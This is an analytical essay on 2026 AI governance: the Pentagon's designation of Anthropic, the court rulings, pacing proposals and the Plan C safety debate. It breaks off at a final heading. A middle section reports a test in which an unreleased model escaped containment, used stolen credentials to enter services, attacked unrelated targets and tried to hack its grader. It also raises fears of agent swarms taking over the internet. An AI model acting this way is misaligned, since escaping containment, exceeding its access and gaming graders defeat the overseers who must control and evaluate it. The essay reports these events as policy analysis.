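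On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created mainly to keep foreign saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

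The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and said no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

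Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least 20 times as much. More than a hundred of its business customers asked what the measures meant for them.

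OpenAI soon agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. Vox reported that the deal's terms seemed to let the government analyse bulk data about Americans, including search histories and GPS records, without a warrant. The Pentagon could therefore get much of what Anthropic had refused to provide.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The district court in California handled the designation made under a 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation made under a broader 2018 law.

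| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product so that it denies the user a function, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

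Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo also warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government no longer relied on that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

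The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning on speech. Anthropic had advocated AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he rejected the new term, so the majority concluded that his refusal caused the designation.

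The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Anthropic's restrictions were as old as its work for the military, and the Pentagon had put up with those too. The dispute became public in the same weeks that the negotiations failed, so the dates alone can't show whether the publicity or the failed negotiations provoked Hegseth. The wording of the memo is better evidence, and it includes complaints about both the press and terms that "would constrain" the department beyond the law. Lin also said the government had to show it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and she found that it hadn't.

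The two courts disagree less about the statutes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law's narrower definition. It held that the test under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever.

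But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading, the Pentagon could designate almost any lab that limits what its models will do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly warned in dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not contractors openly enforcing their terms.

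Her warning should matter to accelerationists, because the companies they invest in also sell to the government. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

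It should also worry Amodei. His plan depends on a law that gives officials power over only four named risks. Congress passed the 2018 law to deal with threats to the supply chain, and eight years later two judges found that it covered a disagreement over contract terms. An official could similarly stretch "loss of control", for instance by arguing that a model trained to refuse some military orders is out of control. Amodei's plan would be safer if it defined each risk narrowly and let a court review the evidence before a ban took effect, except in an emergency.

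On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree. He noted that the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal the California ruling as well. For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

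### The government's argument

The government's best argument is about democracy. Voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces within the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can forbid lawful uses of a system the military depends on, it has some control over how the country fights. Hegseth called this "veto power", and a person could agree with him on this point while disliking the rest of his post.

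The Pentagon also had practical concerns. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission for an exception to one of its two limits. That would be a serious problem during a missile attack. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the contractor's use of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to it.

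Some safety research supports the government's general worry. Officials would be careless to trust a supplier simply because it talked a lot about safety, given the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. The research also supports Anthropic, because autonomous weapons might take part in a coup that soldiers could refuse to join.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put the government's case moderately. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that courts may review national security claims. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, was less measured, calling an early procedural win in April "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military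 confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

These arguments justify testing Claude carefully, buying from several suppliers and dropping Anthropic if its terms are unacceptable, but not Hegseth's announcement that contractors must cut all ties with the company, even in work unrelated to the military. His threat to use the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a company forced to supply its product would have more reason to sabotage it. The government later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's next model, for sensitive cybersecurity work.

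Even so, "unelected tech executives" shouldn't permanently decide how an army may use AI. The June essay proposes that Congress set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for every supplier. This is better than setting them by contract, because the Pentagon couldn't escape the limits by changing suppliers and no company would have a veto.

### Who defended an opponent

Outside groups and individuals can formally support a side in a court case by filing an *amicus* ("friend of the court") brief. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* therefore shows who did so.

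Several defenders of rapid technological progress supported Anthropic. On March 12, three days after Anthropic sued, Dean Ball, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress, Roots of Progress, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others filed a brief on its side. Ball had opposed SB 1047 and had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025. Roots of Progress promotes enthusiasm for technological and industrial progress. The libertarian Cato Institute, the free-speech group FIRE and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a separate brief for Anthropic. All of these people and groups supported the company despite having reason to dislike some of the regulation it wants.

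But they are mostly moderates by e/acc standards. The docket doesn't list Andreessen, Horowitz, Verdon or Sacks as filing for either side. Most people with an opinion about a lawsuit never file a brief, so this doesn't prove they were silent. But anyone alarmed by Andreessen's story about the Biden officials had stronger evidence in this case. His story rests on his memory of a private meeting, while Hegseth threatened to take control of a company's product and then announced the punishment on social media.

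Some of them also had reasons to avoid the subject. Vox names Andreessen and Garry Tan as self-described accelerationists who invested in OpenAI, which gained from Anthropic's exclusion. Sacks and Krishnan had both worked for the administration and had quarrelled with Anthropic's side in 2025. Verdon's comment that concentrating AI had backfired on Anthropic comes close to blaming Anthropic for its own designation, and is hard to reconcile with his support for free speech for AI systems.

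The government had only one outside supporter on the docket, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He argued from military need and presidential authority, neither of which is an accelerationist principle. No accelerationist filed a brief for the Pentagon, which suggests that few wanted to defend the designation in public, even if they enjoyed seeing Anthropic in trouble.

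Defending Anthropic was less of a test for safety advocates, because most already saw it as an ally. Yudkowsky is an exception, and Vox notes that he thinks the company will probably get us all killed. None of the best-known safety organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, appears among the filers, but Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, signed the brief with Ball. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing catastrophic misuse. They may not all be safety advocates, but those at OpenAI were defending a competitor whose work their employer had just taken over.

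A safety advocate who wants the state to be able to stop a model can consistently oppose what Hegseth did, because preventing a company from releasing a dangerous model is different from forcing it to remove a safeguard. A fair process would protect companies in both cases. But advocates of strong licensing can no longer assume the officials in charge will share their idea of safety.

The brief that Ball and Fathom signed reaches the third level of agreement because people who champion technological progress and people who want outside checks on AI made the same specific request to a court. It comes close to the fourth because Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation risked their influence with an administration that had just shown how it treats critics, though nobody has shown that they lost any. The leaders of e/acc did not take this risk in court.

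People in both camps could now ask Congress to write Henderson's reading into the 2018 law, so that the Pentagon could designate a company for deliberate subversion but not for openly refusing a contract term. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else. Safety advocates would gain some protection for labs that set limits on their models, and accelerationists would gain the same protection for their own companies under a future president they distrust.

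## Proposals to pace frontier AI in 2026 and how accelerationists answered

In July 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs petitioned the federal government to help slow AI down. They called this "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing the most capable models without ending AI development. By December, pacing had been the subject of a White House ceremony and then an outline for a federal law. Most accelerationist replies repeated old objections, but one essay argued that people who want fast progress should want pacing too.

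### The July statement and the break-in behind it

The statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The signatories argued that leading labs could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They also said that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

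They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball defended the idea as a plan for slowing down if that became necessary. Nate Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but far from candid.

Noahpinion, an economics blog, identifies three claims behind the letter: labs are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and building an option to slow down is a good response. Accelerationists have the most to say about the third claim, because a person can accept the danger and still expect governments to misuse an option to slow down.

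A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was almost certainly the main reason for the letter. During a test that July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its containment unnoticed and remained on the network for days. It took 17,600 actions in two and a half days and used stolen credentials to get into four services. Hugging Face had trouble reconstructing the attack because thousands of failed attempts hid the ones that worked.

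To safety advocates, this incident showed that a lab could lose control of its own model. Accelerationists pointed out that an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, had helped Hugging Face defend itself, which is a good argument for letting defenders download strong models.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons on September 12 for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

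Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares safety research on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In February, Bostrom had made a similar case for a late pause.

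He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

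The first step gives a lab less privacy but doesn't slow it down. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out the government's power to punish banks, which is what makes those supervisors effective. He also noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the essay's general idea within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The administration then dismissed the worry as a hoax.

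### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on September 29, Huang's Nvidia and Amodei's Anthropic both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing. These include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

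The accord is voluntary and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that at the ceremony the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei called the accord "a start".

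The limits of self-policing became clear the same day, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Auditors might have helped if they could have published such warnings, but executives have little reason to heed them under an accord without penalties.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

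In November, Pachocki suggested that the industry limit AI development based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean.

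On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a broader proposal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their two principles are that these limits should evolve and that labs should have to show their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold.

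OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* combines arguments from both camps. Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, an argument an accelerationist could make, and that humanity must keep control of its future, the main concern of safety advocates. They give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

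Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a fair worry about the first principle, since a limit that moves whenever a lab approaches it does little to constrain the lab. The second principle could stop a lab if someone else judged its safeguards, but it would add little to the accord if each lab judged its own.

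Perplexity is also an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. A model can become much better at hacking or managing other agents by practicing those tasks, without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Someone would have to decide which perplexity is too far beyond human ability, and the score depends on which texts the testers choose.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei published a second essay on the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes five principles for a federal law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

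- **Risk assessment.** A lab assesses the risks each time it begins training a frontier model or using one internally.
- **Testing.** The government or licensed testers can block a release, and can also block training inside the lab.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily becomes a legal duty.
- **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a lab waits before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
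- **Capability thresholds.** A lab can't train or deploy a more capable model without matching improvements in safety and security.

Several of these principles would also restrict a lab's own use of its best model, which tests before public release would not do. Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with the new rules shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits.

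Anthropic announced several steps of its own, which Amodei describes as experiments. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

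Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14 days extremely short. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the second essay, he revised the analogy so that the car slows only to 85 km/h.

We can check this by assuming, as Häggström does, that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. The table shows the longest delay each waiting period could cause. It also shows how many generations could follow one another in a year if training took no time and each model had to help build the next.

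| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Longest delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days (lower end of the proposed law) | 6 | about 1 year |
| 90 days (upper end) | 4 | about 1.5 years |

Häggström is right about the experiment, but the proposed law could provide roughly the year or two that Amodei wants. A fixed wait also matters more as research speeds up. A 60-day wait is a minor nuisance if a generation takes a year, but it triples the time if a generation takes a month.

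The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. A lab could also understate how much more capable a new model is, or label capability research as safety research, because the two often use similar methods. The speed limit would be hard to enforce without the embedded evaluators to catch this.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's plan an improvement that does not go nearly far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

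### "You could just stop"

The most common criticism of the July letter was that its signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for begging the government to halt what they were doing. Sacks expressed this view more positively after the White House ceremony, saying that the labs were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. He treated the accord as settling the matter, which implies that labs are free to pace themselves and need no new rules.

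The signatories answer that labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then race. Telling them that they are free to slow down doesn't change their incentives, since they already had that freedom.

Still, Sinofsky had a point. Four months after Amodei signed a letter saying that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, Anthropic postponed a training run on its own. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it, so the company could absorb one such delay but not many. Competition seems to limit how much a lab can slow down by itself, but the letter overstated this limit by suggesting that a lab can't slow down at all.

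### Regulatory capture and China

Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of technology regulation, called it outrageous for the two leading labs to ask the government to promote worldwide limits on the whole sector. Other critics saw market leaders trying to stop others from catching up. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the labs may be sincere about pacing but would also benefit from it, because it would give them time to reduce the overhangs that rapid model improvement creates. For instance, a lab that replaces its best model less often can earn money from it for longer.

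The charge fits some versions of pacing better than others. Amodei's framework, like his earlier testing plan, could delay a challenger just as it became a threat. A uniform delay tends to preserve the labs' current ranking. The speed limit, however, restrains AI self-improvement, which could let one lab pull far ahead of the others, the danger that both Buterin and Verdon fear. It would most slow the lab whose AI was best at improving itself.

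As an alternative, the entrepreneur Suhail Doshi proposed regulating only the lab that ships an unsafe model. Many accelerationists would prefer this rule because it targets actual wrongdoing. But it wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never shipped the model involved and never meant to. A rule that punished labs for damage caused by their internal models would be better, and it would still let careful labs move as fast as they liked.

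Christian Catalini, an economist, asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Amodei answers that the United States can slow China by restricting chip exports, and that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay fits well within it, but six delays of 60 to 90 days could use it up unless Chinese labs also slowed down or export controls held them back.

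The objection about China is therefore weak against what Anthropic has done but strong against what Amodei wants the law to require. It is even stronger against Lifland's proposal to pace AI for many years, and he acknowledges this by centring his plan on an agreement with China.

Some of the disagreement comes from different expectations of how fast AI will progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that opponents of the July letter imagine progress that is extremely fast by historical standards but modest compared with what its supporters expect. A new power to restrain AI looks like an overreaction if AI will speed up research only somewhat, but ordinary institutions wouldn't have time to respond if AI could go through several generations in a few months. Nearly everyone in this debate says that AI will transform the world, but the two groups can mean futures that call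 for different policies.

### The accelerationist case for pacing

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) tried to persuade accelerationists to support pacing. He summed up his case in the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapted from a military saying. The saying means that a soldier who hurries makes mistakes, and correcting them takes longer than doing the job carefully.

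The same reasoning could apply to AI. Reckless development makes a serious accident more likely, and the public backlash might lead governments to impose restrictions that last for years. Nuclear power, one of Amodei's examples, is a precedent. Someone who wants abundant AI as soon as possible might therefore accept a short delay now to avoid a longer one later.

This argument avoids the main dispute between the camps because it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI could permanently escape human control. Someone who thinks people can repair any damage can still worry about how frightened voters will react to an accident.

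Pacing saves time on average if the delay is shorter than the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the length of the backlash that would follow one. For example, if pacing cuts the chance of an accident from 30% to 10%, and an accident would halt progress for ten years, pacing avoids an average of two years of lost progress, so any shorter delay is worthwhile. If the halt would last only one year, the average saving falls to about ten weeks. A six-week delay would still be worthwhile, though it is hard to believe that six weeks of work could reduce the risk so much, and a delay of a year or two would not be.

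So far, the evidence suggests a short backlash. The Hugging Face incident and the other failures of that summer led to a one-page accord with no penalties. But nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the response to a deadly accident could be far harsher. A backlash confined to the United States wouldn't stop work in China, so it would be less of a delay for AI as a whole, though that would do little to reassure American accelerationists.

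The argument also implies that pacing works much better if all the labs do it, which usually takes an enforceable agreement or a law. Accelerationists may not welcome that. An accident at one lab would bring restrictions on all of them. If five equally risky labs could together cut the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points, one lab acting alone would cut it by only about four. If the backlash to an accident lasted ten years, that smaller cut would save everyone about five months on average, while the careful lab would bear the whole delay and might fall behind its competitors.

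### Who changed position

Brockman, who had helped fund Leading the Future, was proposing by the end of November that labs prove their safeguards work before passing capability thresholds. But he asked for an agreement among labs, which someone who opposes state laws could also support, so he may have changed his view of the danger more than his view of government.

Musk is harder to classify. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, endorsed Sacks's attack on Anthropic's allies in 2025, and supported pacing in September 2026. Huang went from opposing pacing to signing the accord in just over two weeks, but the accord let Nvidia carry on as before. He said at the ceremony that safety is "how trust is earned", which is a reason to run tests but not necessarily to slow down.

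Ball had moved from asking labs for transparency in 2024 to wanting a plan for a slowdown, though he was already a moderate. In November, Buterin supported slowing the race to build data centres. He had suggested a pause built into the hardware almost two years earlier, so this was not much of a change in his position. Parekh and The AI Daily Brief name neither Andreessen nor Verdon among the supporters.

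### Permission and obligation

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes a fragile consensus in Washington and San Francisco in favour of pacing, and complains that nobody knows what the word means. Much of the apparent agreement comes from conflating the claim that labs are free to slow down with the claim that they must. Sacks can accept that labs are free to slow down, since no law ever required them to hurry. Amodei now thinks that they must, and wants the government to be able to block their training runs. OpenAI's proposal is between these views, because Altman and Brockman want a binding standard but don't make clear who would enforce it.

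A single lab may slow down on its own, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Anyone who accepts even the weaker claim, that the industry should pace itself, therefore has reason to support a narrow legal exemption for safety agreements, though the claim's supporters rarely mention this. Accelerationists would want the exemption to expire automatically and to require publication of every agreement, because they fear a secret pact among the largest labs.

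The accord came closest to a joint act. As a proposal for audits and oversight, it reached the third level of agreement because companies whose leaders had publicly disagreed about pacing signed the same text. It doesn't count as joint pacing because it slows nobody down. The July letter contained a specific request about pacing, but most of its known support came from inside the labs, and Ball was the clearest link to the other side.

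Only Anthropic committed to a delay of a definite length, and how much it gave up is hard to measure. It lost time, and probably some sales, but kept the right to end its experiments. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so shareholders didn't seem to consider the delay a serious loss, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

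During the pause in releases, Anthropic's customers have to wait for its strongest models, while its staff can use them subject only to a 14-day limit on capability research. Accelerationists who worry about a widening gap between the labs and everyone else have good reason to dislike this part of the plan, and the 14-day limit is too short to reassure them.

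## Racing for the sake of safety: Scott Alexander against Vitalik Buterin

Despite its delays, Anthropic trains some of the most capable AI models, and some people who fear AI are glad. They think that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, a careful lab should build it first. Their critics, including some in the safety camp, say this makes them accelerationists in practice.

Two people from Anthropic acted in opposite ways in September 2026 despite similar beliefs about AI risk. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes the response of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said nobody at Anthropic yet had a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence,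 but he believed the company was trying its best.

### What Alexander objects to

On October 31, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, attacked the idea that Coxon's course is the only ethical one. He named this idea SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It applies to people and organisations that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem. As Alexander defines it, SURA makes three demands:

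- A company must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
- An employee should quit, even one who works on alignment and thinks the company is morally better than its competitors.
- A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects others, such as China, to keep racing.

He complains that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

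Alexander would much prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He hopes it would last for decades, so that people could solve alignment, find ways to make humans more intelligent, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. He takes the plan letters from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, but combines several of its plans.

Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. It has four steps:

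1. Safety-minded companies build as long a lead as they can over the others.
2. When their AI is on the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause together.
3. They "burn the lead", which means spending that time on alignment research with the help of their very advanced models.
4. Just before a less careful company catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

Alexander calls this a dangerous plan with many subtle points to get right, but he can't think of a better one for a world without a global pause. He says that most of the safety community expected to need something like it until about 2023, when ChatGPT made the public take AI seriously and a global pause began to look more achievable. He supports the effort people have since put into Plan A, but he worries that newer members have never heard of Plan C or think it is an accelerationist trick.

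### How long the pause could last

The pause in Plan C has to end when the nearest company outside the agreement catches up, so its length depends on who joins. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is already following a similar strategy, but will probably have less than a month of lead to use up. By Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, a pause by all the American labs could last longer.

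| Who pauses | Nearest competitor still racing | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Another American lab | Less than a month, on CA23's estimate |
| All American frontier labs | A Chinese lab | Usually no more than 6 to 12 months, on Amodei's estimate |
| Every frontier lab in the world | None | No fixed limit |

The last row is Plan A. The two plans are less different than their names suggest, because Plan C gets safer as more competitors join and becomes a global pause if all of them do.

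Advanced AI could make a short pause more productive, but it could also shorten the pause by helping competitors catch up. Suppose the leading labs are six months ahead at today's pace of research, and near-superintelligent models make all research five times faster. Their competitors would get a similar speed-up as they approached the same level, and might close the gap in about five weeks. In that time, the leaders would still do only about six months' worth of alignment research at today's pace. Their main advantage would be being able to study models much closer to the dangerous ones.

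### When quitting is worth the cost

Alexander's case against SURA depends on how well Plan C would work. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 50% under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 58%. If a campaign for SURA drives careful people out of the labs and reduces the chance of survival under Plan C to 40%, it has to raise the chance of a global pause to 36% to keep the overall chance at 58%.

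Now suppose that Plan C offers only a 10% chance of survival, and that SURA cuts this to 5%. The campaign then breaks even if it raises the chance of a global pause from 20% to about 25%. People who think that a hurried attempt at alignment will almost certainly fail therefore have little reason to protect Plan C. Alexander doubts that SURA would raise the chance of a pause much, if at all.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a large share of the futures in which humanity survives come through Plan C, and considers this Alexander's best point. But he doubts there is usually a trade-off. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans, though extreme ones could damage Plan C. He also thinks the world can prepare for both plans while a given person works on only one.

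Coxon's resignation offers some support for Mowshowitz's view. Within days, the heads of several labs had endorsed pacing, which would help with a joint pause of any kind. But lab employees had already asked the government for help in July, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed many people, so it is hard to know how much his resignation changed. Coxon had also worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so we can learn little from his example about the demand that alignment researchers quit too. Losing them would do more obvious damage to Plan C.

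Mowshowitz also has a moral objection. Deontology is the view that certain acts are wrong even when they have good consequences. Mowshowitz doesn't hold that view, but he says that building something that might kill everyone seems wrong by its standards, and he thinks anyone who does so needs a very good reason. Alexander's reason is that someone worse will otherwise do it, but many people in an arms race would give the same reason.

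### Irving's conditional pause

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause and admitted as much deep in the essay. Irving proposes a better one:

1. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research as well.
2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, and offers to adapt the definition as other companies and countries join.
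3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, training resumes.

This answers Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan if the race continues. The lab keeps its staff and income, and can still fall back on Plan C, though with a shorter lead.

Suppose a lab pauses for six weeks, after which either its competitors join a pause that lasts a year in total, or they ignore it and the lab resumes. Either way, the lab loses six weeks of its lead. If a month of alignment research under Plan C is worth three months of research now, those six weeks would have been worth four and a half months of present-day research. A failed pause provides only a month and a half, a net loss of three months, while a successful one provides twelve, a net gain of seven and a half. Attempting the pause is therefore worthwhile if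 its chance of success is above about 29%.

That is a fairly high bar for a single lab, since competitors might use the pause to catch up. But the bar is lower if research now is worth nearly as much as research later, or if the pause also persuades governments to act.

Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory. Irving says "we will pause if you do" isn't always easier for a company to agree to than "we will pause", because the company has to decide later whether its competitors have really paused. The evidence will be ambiguous, and companies don't tend to act on ambiguous evidence. The same difficulty affects the second step of Plan C, in which several competitors have to agree that they are on the brink of superintelligence and stop at the same time, with more at stake than ever.

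Lifland's plan for a national pause before talks with China has a similar structure. Both combine a unilateral stop with a fallback, which Alexander's division between SURA and Plan C tends to obscure.

### Buterin's charge

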